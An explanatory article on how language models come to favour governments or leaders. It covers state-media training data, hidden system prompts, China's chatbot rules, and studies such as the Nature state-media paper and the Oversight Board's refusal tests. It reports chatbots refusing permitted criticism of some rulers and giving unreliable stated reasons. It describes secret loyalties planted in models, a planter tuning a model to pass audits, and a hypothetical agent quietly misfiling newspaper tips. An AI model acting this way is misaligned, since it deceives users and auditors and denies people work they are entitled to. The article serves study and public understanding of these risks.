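# Language models that promote a real government or leader: misuse, harms and responsible research

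## What does it mean for a language model to favour a government or leader?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned to produce text from an enormous collection of writing. Companies build chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek around these models. People use them to look things up, to draft and summarise, and increasingly to carry out whole tasks on a computer, and many of their questions concern governments and politicians. A model's answers can favour a leader by flattering her, omitting what would embarrass her, or holding her to a gentler standard than her rivals. Sometimes nobody planned this, and sometimes a government, a party, a company or a single employee arranged it without readers knowing.

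Researchers use the term *principal* for the person, party or government whose interests a model serves or favours. The term comes from the law of agency, in which an agent, such as a broker, acts on behalf of a principal and owes them loyalty. Chatbot users normally assume that they are the principal, but a model that secretly favours a party, government or leader has a second one. A model's "loyalty" refers to a pattern in its output and implies nothing about feelings.

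### How developers build a chatbot, and where a favour can enter

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that developers build a chatbot in stages that often overlap, and that different companies sometimes carry out different stages. The firm whose name appears on a chatbot may therefore know little about how the underlying model was built.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers gather text from the internet, clean it, remove duplicates and filter out what they consider harmful. The model then works through the collection, predicting the next word or word fragment at each point. A training procedure compares each prediction with the real text and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the correct prediction slightly more likely next time. Political favour can enter here through the proportions of the text. If most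 of what the collection holds about a president comes from her own press office, the model will tend to describe her in the press office's terms. This is why state-coordinated media (news text that a government scripts or curates, including copies on other sites) matter here. Filters can also skew a collection. *From Bias to Positionality* (Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues, 2026) traces how a model acquires a point of view layer by layer, and cites the case of C4, a large collection of web text whose filter was meant to remove harmful material but also removed African-American English and LGBTQ text.

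A freshly pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers then fine-tune it on chosen examples of good answers, and they often pay people to compare pairs of answers and train the model towards the preferred ones. Someone has to decide what a good answer is. Some developers publish that decision as a "constitution" or model specification, though Murray-Rust and colleagues note that models commonly fail to follow such documents. Favouritism towards a government or leader can enter through the choice of examples, the instructions to the raters, or the raters' own opinions. According to Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, such biases are often unintentional but sometimes deliberate.

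A finished model still needs standing instructions, such as to keep answers short or suggest healthy recipes. It receives them in a *system prompt*, a text that accompanies the user's message and normally takes precedence over it. As *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) describes, the company that developed the model writes one layer of this text, and a company that builds an application on top can add another without seeing the first. The user sees neither. Microsoft offers businesses that use OpenAI's models on its cloud service suggested wording that instructs the model to respectfully decline to reveal its rules. A sentence about a politician in a system prompt would be part of every conversation the chatbot has.

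Neumann and colleagues also tested whether the placement of information affects a model's answers. They gave six commercial models the same details about a person's group (50 descriptors covering religion, ethnicity, political opinion, health and so on), in the system prompt in some runs and in the user's message in others. All six models produced more biased descriptions of demographic groups when the details were in the system prompt, and the gap was wider in larger models. This shows that information can affect answers differently when it is in the hidden system prompt rather than the visible user message. The experiment did not include politicians, so it leaves open how far a system prompt could bias a model's account of a leader.

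Many chatbots search the web or a set of files while answering and add what they find to the model's input. If the search tool ranks ministry pages first, the answers will lean towards the ministry's view even if the model itself has no bias.

How suddenly a favour appears can help show where it came from. A company can rewrite a system prompt in minutes, whereas a bias from the pretraining text lasts until somebody trains it out or retrains the model from scratch, so a change that appears overnight points to the prompt or the search sources. The user's wording also strongly affects the answer, so one odd answer is weak evidence that a model favours anyone. Murray-Rust and colleagues cite research in which the framing around the questions accounted for about 90% of the variation in models' answers to the political compass, a questionnaire that sorts opinions on an economic and a social scale.

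### From slant to covert promotion

The mildest term is *slant*, a measurable tilt in a model's answers, whatever its cause. Every model has some. Fisher and colleagues argue that complete political neutrality is impossible in both theory and practice, because the moderate middle is itself a political position, declining to take a side helps whichever side is already stronger, and the text and ratings that go into a model come from people with opinions. On this view, developers can only approximate neutrality, to a greater or lesser degree. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) measures slant by having models predict votes on motions that real parliaments had already decided and comparing the results with the parties' own votes. Leading models came out left-leaning or centrist, with a clear negative bias towards right-conservative parties.

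*Favouritism* is narrower. It means a slant towards one principal compared with similar principals, so nobody can establish it by looking at a single country or politician. A flattering account of one president may come from a model that flatters all presidents. Detecting favouritism therefore requires a *matched control*, which is the same test with a comparable politician or country swapped in. *Poli-Bias* (2026) applies this idea to international conflicts. It swaps the roles of two countries in a hypothetical scenario and has a second model judge whether the answers treat one country more gently. The judge scores five dimensions, and each score is positive if country A is treated better, negative if country B is, and zero otherwise. The scores are added up, the judge repeats the exercise with the material in the opposite order, and the two totals are averaged. An average above 1 counts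 as favouring A, one below −1 as favouring B, and anything between as no favour.

Averaging matters because single verdicts are noisy. Suppose the first order gives 4 points in A's favour and the second gives 2 in B's. The mean is 1 point in A's favour, which the rule counts as no favour, but a tester who stopped after the first reading would have reported a strong one. When the researchers checked the rule against human annotators, the two named the same country in 96% of the pairs where both named a side. Most of the remaining disagreement was about whether a pair leaned in any direction. *Poli-Bias* also warns that a country coming off better in the test does not mean that the model endorses it, and this caution applies to the whole subject.

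A *state-aligned model* is one whose answers follow a government's positions because of law, ownership or its training data. The term covers both a chatbot whose makers must obey a censorship law and one that was merely trained on a lot of official news, so we learn little from the label alone. To distinguish such cases, we need to ask whether someone intended the favour, whether users know of it, and whether the model can act for the government or leader or only speak for them.

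Intent is the hardest of these to establish from outside. Murray-Rust and colleagues distinguish what a model's makers believe, what they intend it to do and what it does, because the three often differ. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) describes an experiment in which models advised on a business decision after receiving a document revealing that the chief executive's bonus depended on reaching a target for operating income. Cutting investment would help to reach the target at the expense of the company's long-term value. Models that reported to the chief executive tilted their advice towards the bonus, although nobody had told them to favour their supervisor and their instructions explicitly called for objectivity. A model can therefore favour a powerful person because of whom it reports to. Intent was also unclear to outsiders in July 2025, when Grok 4, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI,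 was found to consult Musk's views before answering some political questions. xAI said this was unintended.

It is easier to settle whether users know that a model favours someone, provided one asks what exactly they know. A warning under the chat window that the model can make mistakes does not disclose whom it favours. Patients and clients assume that a doctor or lawyer acts in their interest, and *AI loyalty* (2020) proposed a similar standard for machines. A loyal system keeps conflicts of interest small, makes the remaining ones visible and puts the user's interests first. Secret instructions to favour someone else break that standard. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) describes a shopping assistant whose operator has told it, in the system prompt, to favour certain sellers even when they charge more. A human agent may not secretly profit from work done for a principal, but under present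 law the rule does not seem to cover software. The structure is the same when an operator secretly tells a model to favour a political party.

The last distinction has become more important as companies give models tools. A model that only writes text can influence what its reader thinks, but an *agent*, which can also send messages, run programs or sort files, can act for a principal in ways no reader sees.

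*Covert promotion* is favouritism that someone deliberately put into a model without telling users. *Secret loyalty* is the broader case, in which someone has intentionally caused a model to advance a principal's interests, in words or actions, without disclosing it.

### Secret loyalty and its two dimensions

The second definition comes from *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026), a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning. It describes a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor while operators, auditors and users remain unaware of the loyalty. That actor, the principal, could be a foreign state, an executive at an AI company or some other powerful actor. An auditor conducts *audits*, which are structured attempts to find out whether a model has undisclosed behaviour. The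 accompanying post, *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, adds that someone must have caused the loyalty intentionally.

Other writers define secret loyalty differently. The essay *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* requires the model to conceal its loyalty from legitimate actors, including the developer, which would exclude favouritism that a company as a whole had agreed to install and hide from the public. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?*, another essay from the same circle of researchers, also counts accidental loyalties, for instance where a badly designed training signal happens to reward pleasing the chief executive. For political favouritism, the definition should include loyalties that the company knows about but hides from the public, and exclude accidental ones. Voters are equally unaware of the favouritism whether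 or not the company's board knew, and favouritism that nobody chose calls for correction more than investigation.

The same essay distinguishes loyalty from agreement. Suppose a president supports nuclear power and a model argues for it. If she changes her mind, a loyal model would change its position too, because it promotes whatever she wants. A model that merely agreed with her would go on arguing for nuclear power. Besides advocacy, a loyal model may do better work or have fewer scruples when a request seems to come from the principal, or it may trust the principal's character and word more than is reasonable.

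Kwon and colleagues describe secret loyalties along two dimensions. *Activation breadth* is the range of situations in which the loyalty is active. At the narrow end, it activates only on a particular signal, such as a password or a feature of the computer network. At the broad end, the model checks every interaction for a chance to help the principal. *Action-space breadth* is how freely the model chooses what to do. At the narrow end, it produces one fixed output or takes one action specified in advance. At the broad end, it uses its own judgement about what would serve the principal best.

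When a model promotes a government or leader is independent of how much freedom it has in doing so. A model could look for an opening in every conversation but always take the same small action, such as recommending one government news site. Another could act only inside a single ministry but do whatever seemed useful there. Covert promotion usually falls somewhere between these extremes. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* describes a hypothetical model that stays helpful and harmless on 99% of queries but nudges readers towards Pyongyang's framings on the Korean peninsula, nuclear policy or sanctions. This model activates on a few topics and has some freedom in choosing its words.

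Researchers have built models with narrow secret loyalties. These are *model organisms*, models deliberately given a known flaw so that it can be studied. Kwon and colleagues list as an open question whether present methods could produce broad loyalties, in which the model itself judges when and how to act.

### One question, five models

Sarovia is an invented country, and Oda Renck is its invented president. Inflation has fallen from 11% to 4% during her six years in office, though the central bank had begun to raise interest rates before her election. She built a motorway to the coast. In her fourth year she postponed the regional elections, and the constitutional court later ruled that she had broken the law. Pavel Hald, the president of a neighbouring country, has a very similar record, including an unlawful postponement of elections. A Sarovian voter asks five chatbots whether Renck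 has been a good president.

The first model has an ordinary slant. Its training text happened to contain far more Sarovian government news than anything else. Its reply credits Renck with the fall in inflation, praises the motorway and mentions "some legal disputes" near the end. The voter cannot tell from this reply that anything is wrong. If he also asks about Hald, the court ruling appears in the second sentence, and he has reason to suspect favouritism. He still doesn't know what caused it, and the developer may not know either.

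The second chatbot operates under censorship. It says it cannot discuss the president, then gives a full account of Hald, including Hald's failings. Fisher and colleagues count refusal among the clearer responses a model can give, because the user knows he has received no answer, but they add that refusing on only one side makes the whole system biased. The voter can see that information is missing and guess why. He would find it harder to notice what Fisher and colleagues call avoidance, an on-topic reply that does not answer the question. For example, a chatbot might say that Sarovian presidents serve for seven years and live in a palace built in 1880, and a hurried reader could take this for an answer.

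Renck's own party runs the third. Its reply is the most one-sided of the five, praising lower inflation, a new motorway and a strong leader without mentioning the court. But the voter also knows more about this reply than about the other four, because the party's name is at the top of the page. He knows whose case he is reading and can discount it as he would a leaflet. The label does not make the content harmless, as Fisher and colleagues point out about labelled bias in general.

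In the fourth case, an employee of the company has secretly inserted a preference for Renck during fine-tuning. The reply credits her with the fall in inflation, praises the motorway and mentions "some legal disputes" near the end. It is word for word the same as the first chatbot's reply, so the voter cannot tell the two apart from the text. A comparison with Hald would show that both chatbots favour Renck, but not why. Asking the chatbot about its instructions does not help, because models' answers to such questions are unreliable. The evidence of what the employee did is in the training data, the logs and the employee's memory, which an auditor with access to the company might examine but the public cannot.

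The fifth model has a broad secret loyalty, and it gives the best answer. It sets the fall in inflation beside the central bank's earlier decisions and explains the court ruling in plain terms, leaving the voter well informed. Meanwhile, a Sarovian newspaper uses the same model as an agent to sort tips from readers, and it keeps putting messages about the postponed elections in the folder that editors open last. To the editors, this looks like ordinary, slightly clumsy sorting, and the voter has seen no evidence of the loyalty.

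| Chatbot | Did someone intend the favour? | Do users know? | Does it speak or act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary slant | No | No, and the developer may not either | Speaks |
| Censorship | Yes | They see a refusal, seldom who ordered it | Withholds speech |
| Labelled party chatbot | Yes | Yes | Speaks |
| Covert promotion | Yes | No | Speaks |
| Secret loyalty (broad) | Yes | No | Speaks and acts |

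### Why covertness and intent matter

Slant alone can't define the subject, because every language model would then belong to it, and the party chatbot, which gave the most lopsided answer of the five, would be the worst offender. Secrecy matters because it removes the ordinary defences. Kwon and colleagues reason that governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with loyalties that a company declares, for example in a published specification, but that a secret loyalty is built to escape all three. Open loyalty can also be dangerous. *AI-enabled coups*, an analysis by the research organisation Forethought of how a small group might use AI to seize power, lists AI workers openly loyal to a leader as a separate danger from secret loyalties. But people can at least see an open loyalty and argue about it.

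The case for treating intent as essential is less obvious, since a voter who reads about "some legal disputes" is equally misled whether an employee or an accident put the phrase there. Intent matters because it changes what investigators face. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* observes that a person who plants a loyalty can study the tests and adjust the model until it passes, whereas no one does this for an accidental loyalty. That person also leaves traces in data and logs, risks their career and liberty, and must choose from a fairly short list of plausible principals. A deliberate loyalty also comes with someone ready to use it. The essay adds that if accidental loyalties turn out to be common, they will make deliberate ones easier to hide. An investigator who shows that a chatbot treats Renck more kindly than Hald has found favouritism, but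 to call it covert promotion, she still has to find the person who arranged it without disclosing it.

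## Do chatbots favour governments even when nobody intended it?

Sarovia's accidental case, in which a chatbot favours President Renck because government news dominated its training text, has a close real-world counterpart. Waight, Yang and colleagues argue in *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, May 2026) that governments already influence chatbots they neither own nor regulate. Where a government controls the press, a good part of the web text in a model's training data repeats what the government wrote. Five of the paper's six studies are on China, and the researchers concede that each study taken alone has other possible explanations.

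The researchers chose China because it has a large presence online and one of the least free presses in the world. Chinese and English also share few word fragments, so a question in Chinese should draw mainly on what a model learned from Chinese text. To recognise state-coordinated media, the researchers used two collections. One held 530,694 articles from party and commercial newspapers, which they had traced to central government scripts. The other held 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought and carries approved content from official sources.

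### Government text in the training data

The researchers searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training multilingual models, for documents that shared long runs of words with the state-coordinated news. The overlap had to be long enough that human readers generally suspected copying. Of nearly 190 million documents, more than 3.1 million matched, or 1.64%. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was higher, from 3.28% to 23.98% depending on the keyword, while documents about football or the weather stayed near the average.

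Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who excluded those sites would have kept most of the government's text. The matching documents outnumbered Chinese-language Wikipedia pages by about 41 to 1. The ratio fell to 12 to 1 when the researchers used the same matching method to find copies of Wikipedia text, which is probably the fairer comparison.

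Outsiders do not know exactly what OpenAI and Anthropic train their commercial models on, so the researchers tested whether those models had memorised state-coordinated news. They picked the 1,000 phrases of 20 words most typical of that news and about as many typical of other Chinese web text. They gave five models the first ten words of each phrase and checked whether the model produced a near copy of the rest. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, at least as often as they completed the ordinary ones. The state phrases were harder to predict, so easy guessing does not explain this result. A model that can finish such a phrase has very probably seen it in training, but this does not show how the text affected its answers.

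### An experiment with a small model

Measuring that effect directly would mean training a large commercial model twice, once with the government's text and once without it. That costs too much, and outsiders do not know the companies' methods. Waight and colleagues instead used Llama 2, a fairly small model from Meta that anyone can download and whose training data included very little Chinese. They continued the pretraining of separate copies on different Chinese texts. One copy was trained on news that the government had scripted, another on unscripted articles from the same state-controlled press, similar in topic and date, and another on ordinary Chinese web pages. All the copies then went through the same English fine-tuning. For each of 144 prompts about China, GPT-4o, a stronger model from OpenAI, compared each copy's answer with the original model's and chose the one more favourable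 to the Chinese government.

The judge preferred the copy's answer almost 80% of the time after the copy was trained on only 6,400 scripted articles, compared with the 50% or so expected if the extra text had no effect. Unscripted state news and web pages also raised the figure, but by less. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the copy trained on web pages said that it is. The copy trained on unscripted state news denied it and described a hybrid system, and the copy trained on scripted news answered that China is a democracy. The effect carried over to traditional Chinese, Japanese and, more weakly, Korean, all of which share some characters or word fragments with simplified Chinese. It also carried over to English.

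This is the only one of the six studies that establishes the government's text as a cause, because the researchers chose what text each copy received. It also shows that scripted wording had an effect beyond that of other state-controlled news about similar events. But the copies were trained on the experimental text last, and later text probably influences a model more than earlier text. Commercial developers mix such news in with their other training text, so its effect on their models may well be smaller. Waight and colleagues claim only to have shown a plausible mechanism.

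### The same question in Chinese and English

If Chinese government news has affected commercial models, the effect should be strongest when people ask in Chinese. In November 2023, the researchers asked GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, the same political questions in Chinese and English. They translated the answers to hide the original language, and nine research assistants chose the answer that reflected better on the country, institution or leader in question. They chose the answer originally in Chinese 75.3% of the time for questions about China and 52.8% of the time for questions about other subjects, which is close to the 50% expected by chance. The researchers had preregistered the test.

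The researchers then extended the test to six countries and four models, using language models as judges. On China, the judges found the Chinese-language reply more favourable in 68.8% of cases for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. Within each company, the larger model showed the larger difference. The Chinese replies were also often more favourable to Russia and North Korea, but there was no clear pattern for the United States and Britain. To check whether the slant reaches ordinary users, the researchers repeated the comparison with 822 questions from real ChatGPT conversations and 130 from Chinese question-and-answer websites, all mentioning Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. All the models again gave more favourable answers in Chinese.

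These percentages count how often one reply was kinder, even if only slightly. In an example from *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech*, an Associated Press story (Tang, 2026), ChatGPT replied in English that China is not generally considered a democracy, and in Chinese that it depends on how you define democracy. The Chinese answer is vaguer and more comfortable for the government, but it is far from a slogan.

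The researchers changed only the language of the question, so we can say that the language caused the difference. The role of state-coordinated media is an inference. People who write in Chinese may be warmer towards China than people who write in English for reasons unrelated to the Publicity Department, the Communist Party's propaganda body. The comparison also doesn't show which answer is more accurate.

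### Thirty-seven countries

If a controlled press has this effect in China, it should have it elsewhere. Waight and colleagues tested this in 37 countries, including Turkmenistan, Vietnam, Poland and Norway, each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of its national language. This condition matters because text in a language spoken in many countries mixes news published under many governments. They put 4,941 prompts about these countries, their institutions and their leaders to four models, in English and in the national language, and compared the results with the countries' scores on the World Press Freedom Index. Where the press was less free, the national-language answers were more favourable to the government than the English ones. Where it was freest, the two were about equal, or the national-language answers were slightly harsher.

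This result is correlational. Countries with a controlled press differ from Norway in many other ways, including how much their citizens publish online and how openly they complain. But the pattern was specific to questions about the country itself, which suggests that the models are not simply more polite in certain languages, and it persisted when Spanish or Chinese replaced English as the comparison. The test cannot separate the effect of a government adding its own text to the web from the effect of it removing other people's. A model trained on Turkmen text might praise the government because official praise is plentiful or because criticism is missing.

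The researchers carried out the Chinese–English comparisons in 2023 and 2024, and the memory test and the 37-country comparison in January and February 2025. Companies have since replaced all of the models involved. Waight and colleagues repeated those tests with newer models on a companion website, and the main findings held. Every newer model still answered more favourably in Chinese than in English about China's leaders and institutions. Across 38 countries, the correlation between press freedom and pro-government answers was −0.89, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect negative one. This correlation doesn't measure how large the slant is. The newer models also completed far more of the state phrases than the older ones had, as expected, because larger models memorise more of everything.

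DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China of nine newer models in both languages. Its developer is a Chinese company that has to follow state rules on what its models may output. In the original paper, an earlier DeepSeek model gave a more pro-China answer than GPT-4o on 99% of the prompts. American models are much less favourable to China than DeepSeek's, whatever effect Chinese news has on them.

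### How models rate world leaders

Comparing two answers shows which is kinder, but does not give a score for a particular leader. In *Democratic or Authoritarian?* (EACL 2026), Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues built a measure called FavScore that does. They adapted 39 questions from public opinion surveys, such as whether the respondent approves of a leader's handling of the economy, whether the leader can get things done and whether the country is going in the right direction. They put these questions to eight models, in English and Mandarin, about the leaders of all 197 states that the United States recognises.

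A model answers each question on a scale from 1 to 4. The researchers convert each answer *x* into a score *s* = (*x* − 2.5) / 1.5, so 1 becomes −1, 3 (mild approval) becomes about 0.33, and 4 becomes +1. The FavScore is the average of these scores over the 39 questions. The researchers classify leaders as democratic or authoritarian using the regime categories of the V-Dem Institute, a research body that rates democracies.

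In English, all eight models rated democratic leaders higher than authoritarian ones, by an average of 0.14 to 0.24. That is between a fifth and a third of one step on the original scale, so the models leaned towards democratic leaders without condemning authoritarian ones. This preference need not be a fault, because leaders who jail their critics may deserve lower ratings. Comparing languages is more informative, because the leaders stay the same. All eight models rated authoritarian leaders higher in Mandarin than in English, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that models favour these leaders more in Mandarin.

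The study's figures support a weaker claim, because six of the eight models also rated democratic leaders higher in Mandarin. Ministral, a small model from the French company Mistral, moved from −0.21 to 0.28 for authoritarian leaders and from −0.02 to 0.31 for democratic ones, so it seems to rate leaders in general more favourably in Mandarin. The gap between the two groups narrowed in six models and widened slightly in Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 Beta. DeepSeek V3 fits the researchers' conclusion most clearly. Its average for democratic leaders stayed at 0.20 while its average for authoritarian leaders rose from 0.02 to 0.15. The researchers ran the questions only once per leader, model and language, and they warn that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 3 Beta refused too often for their scores to mean much.

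The researchers also asked each model to name role models for 222 nationalities, a question that does not mention politics. Between 30% and 50% of the names were political figures. A judge model classed 35.9% of these political figures as authoritarian when the question was in English and 42.0% when it was in Mandarin. For Syria, Gemini 2.5 Flash named Bashar al-Assad. A model may take "role model" to mean someone historically important, and defining the term reduced such answers but did not eliminate them.

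### Refusing to criticise some rulers

A chatbot can also help a leader by declining to work against him. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (July 2026) tested how ten models from six companies responded to requests for criticism of governments around the world. The Board is a group of outside experts who review Meta's content decisions. Meta funds the Board through an independent trust but had no role in the study, which included one of Meta's models.

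The researchers chose five places that actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have no such laws or do not enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). In each place they picked four targets, such as a named leader, the leader's office, a governing institution and the government as a whole. They wrote seven requests, including a protest flyer, a satirical limerick and yes-or-no questions about whether the target deserved support. In March 2026 they sent every request to every model five times, in English and from an address in Australia, and collected 13,524 usable responses.

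On average, the models refused to write the flyer or limerick in 14% of cases for the permissive places and 34% for the restrictive ones. After allowing for differences between models, places and targets, the Board estimates that the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times higher for the restrictive places. The uncertainty range is wide (2.75 to 27.1), partly because there were only ten places. Refusal rates also varied widely between models.

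| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash (Google) | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast (xAI) | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 23% | 24% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 0% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 1% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 16% | 59% |

Two of Google's models are at opposite ends of the problem, which suggests that the problem depends on how a company trains each model and is avoidable. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the flyer all five times for Donald Trump and King Charles, but refused all five times for Xi Jinping, the Saudi crown prince Mohammed bin Salman and King Vajiralongkorn of Thailand. Some of its refusals said that it could not create such material about any political leader, although it wrote the flyers about Trump. When Gemini 3 Pro refused to criticise the kings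 of Thailand and Cambodia, it often cited laws against insulting the monarch, although those laws did not apply to a user in Australia. The Board cautions that a model's stated reasons are not a reliable account of why it refused.

Taiwan does not fit the Board's explanation that the models reflect speech laws. It is a free society, yet requests about it had the fifth-highest refusal rate among the ten places. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of the requests about Taiwan and 7.5% of those about the other four permissive places. A more likely reason is that the model learned in training to treat anything related to the dispute between China and Taiwan as sensitive. The same caution may explain some of the refusals about China.

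The opinion questions also suggest that caution matters more than approval. The models refused 41% of these questions for both permissive and restrictive governments. When they did answer, they were more likely to recommend supporting the permissive governments, but also more likely to say that there were no good reasons to protest against the restrictive ones. Llama 4 Maverick never recommended supporting an authority in a restrictive place, often citing human rights, yet it advised against protesting against Xi and refused all five requests for a flyer about him. Of 232 answers that advised against protesting in restrictive places, 133 gave risk as a reason, compared with 18 of 145 for the permissive places. The models seem to have learned that criticising these governments is dangerous, and they apply that caution even to people who are not at risk. This benefits the ruler as much as a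 favourable answer would, because somebody in Brisbane who wants a leaflet about Saudi Arabia does not get one. Both DeepSeek models did show something closer to approval. DeepSeek-V3 answered all 60 of its opinion questions about China favourably, and DeepSeek-R1 gave favourable answers 84% of the time about China and 2% of the time about Turkey.

The researchers queried the models directly, with the cloud providers' additional filters switched off, so people using the companies' own apps may get different answers. Nicolas Suzor, a member of the Board, says in *An Export We Don't Want* that they do not know exactly why the differences occur. The Board suggests that the weaker ones may come from the training text and the more consistent ones from fine-tuning, where a company may also be trying to limit its legal risk. Tang reports that several of the companies did not immediately reply to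 emails from the Associated Press about the findings, and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI responded to questions about the *Nature* study.

### The dispute over the Pravda network

Waight and colleagues found no evidence that any government had set out to change what chatbots say, but some people believe that Russia has. The Pravda network is a large group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. Few people read the sites, so some researchers suspect that their real purpose is to supply text to the programs that collect it for AI companies. In 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested leading chatbots on false claims the network had spread and found that the chatbots often repeated them. NewsGuard treated this as a sign that the strategy was working.

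Later that year, a study in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* examined the same question and attributed the problem to gaps in the available information. According to this explanation, a chatbot falls back on the network's pages when few reliable sources have covered a topic, and is less likely to use them when many have.

Both sides accept that chatbots sometimes repeat the network's claims, but they disagree about how widespread this is and what it means. The network may have changed the models through pretraining, or chatbots may find its articles when they search the web. Audits that start from the network's own false stories cannot distinguish these explanations, because the stories concern obscure subjects on which the network has little competition, and both explanations predict a high rate of repetition there. Well-covered subjects provide a better test. If pretraining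 is the cause, the network's claims should appear on those subjects too, and should persist when the chatbot cannot search the web. If search is the cause, the problem should mostly disappear once reliable outlets write about the subject. The search explanation seems better for now, because it assumes the network has done less. It is not entirely reassuring, though, because someone who invents an event can publish the only article about it, which leads a chatbot to cite that article.

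### What a government could learn from this

A government that wants favourable chatbots needs no access to the companies that make them. Waight and colleagues expect an institution's influence to be strongest when it publishes a great deal, phrases its key ideas consistently, and writes in a language that few people outside the country use and that is scarce in training text. By that reasoning, the government of a small country with its own language and a controlled press may have more influence over what chatbots tell its citizens than a much larger one that publishes in English. Such a government also has an advantage because state outlets often put all their articles online for free, while independent newspapers increasingly charge readers and some have sued AI companies to keep their work out of training.

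However, the evidence does not show that a deliberate campaign would work. China built its press system over decades to influence people, and any effect on chatbots is a by-product. No government would make such an effort for that purpose alone. A government that tried to reproduce the effect would have to wait for companies to train new models, could not tell which of its articles they had used, and would find it hard to steer the answer to any particular question. Developers can also reduce the effect. Carlos Carrasco-Farré, a researcher at Esade Business School whom Tang interviewed, recommends that they stop treating thousands of copies of one official story as independent sources, and that they test their models in many languages. Waight and colleagues point out that a company could also hide the difference between languages, for example by translating every question into English before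 the model answers it, without removing the government's influence on the model.

Publishing these findings has made it harder for future investigators to tell whether a government intended a chatbot's slant. Until recently, a government was unlikely to have planned to influence chatbots through its newspapers, because nobody had shown that newspapers had this effect. Now a ministry that makes its archive free to read may want to reach human readers, to get its articles into the next training set, or both, and the articles would be identical in each case.

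## What happens when a government or an owner sets a chatbot's politics?

A government that publishes a lot of news can influence chatbots only indirectly, and it cannot control any particular answer. Regulating the developer or editing the chatbot's instructions gives more direct influence. China's government has regulated the political content of chatbots since 2023. Among companies, the best-documented cases concern Elon Musk's chatbot, Grok.

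### What China's rules require

The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, and six other central government bodies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* on 10 July 2023, and the Measures took effect on 15 August. They apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. They exempt universities and companies that develop models without offering them to that public.

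Article 4 requires providers to uphold the "Core Socialist Values", the Communist Party's official values. It prohibits content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity, as well as obscenity and content that promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred. It also calls for accurate and reliable answers. The Measures do not name Xi Jinping or order companies to praise anyone. But the ban on harming the nation's image restricts criticism far more than praise, so a company can comply by making its model more favorable to the government than the facts warrant.

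Services that can influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms with the state. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop it, correct the model through further training and report the matter. Inspectors can ask where the training data came from, and regulators can suspend a service that refuses to make corrections. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the internet regulator can have other agencies block it.

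### How compliance is tested

The Measures do not say how much harm to the nation's image is too much, but technical standards express the limit as percentages. The first version was *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. Its successor is the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard in force since 1 November 2025. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped to draft it. It is formally a recommended standard, but it is meant to support the registration and testing of public services, so a company that needs to register has good reason to follow it. The American research centre that translated it into English doubts that China can enforce the stricter parts, because Chinese companies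 compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

The standard lists 31 kinds of risk. Eight concern socialist values, nine concern discrimination, and the others include privacy, copyright and unreliable medical information. Regulators anywhere would recognize many of the 31. The developer has to pass several tests.

| What the developer checks | Smallest sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|
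| Each source of training text, before and after collection | Not specified | No more than 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content |
| The training data, by hand | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Answers to questions from a bank of 2,000 or more | 1,000 questions | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% |

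A model could fail half the questions on socialist values and still pass the 90% test if it answered everything else acceptably. Each of the eight risks in that category needs at least 50 questions. At that minimum, a bank of 2,000 would contain 400 such questions, and a random draw of 1,000 would include about 200. Failing half of those would mean failing about 10% of the test.

The questions in the refusal tests that a model should answer have to include some on China's political system, image, history and "heroic martyrs". A developer therefore can't protect itself by having the model decline everything about the Party, because the model would fail the tests. The model has to give answers on these subjects that don't count as harmful. The standard gives no reason for limiting refusals, and an ordinary wish for useful chatbots would explain it. Still, the limit pushes developers away from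 open refusals and towards evasive answers, which are harder to notice.

These requirements apply to every stage of development. Developers filter the pretraining text, and the 2024 version also barred them from training on information that China's cybersecurity rules block. The 2025 standard suggests fine-tuning on examples that human annotators have marked for safety, and on the test questions themselves. The 2024 version also included an instruction to guide the model towards "positive" content in all conversations, which the corresponding section of the 2025 standard omits.

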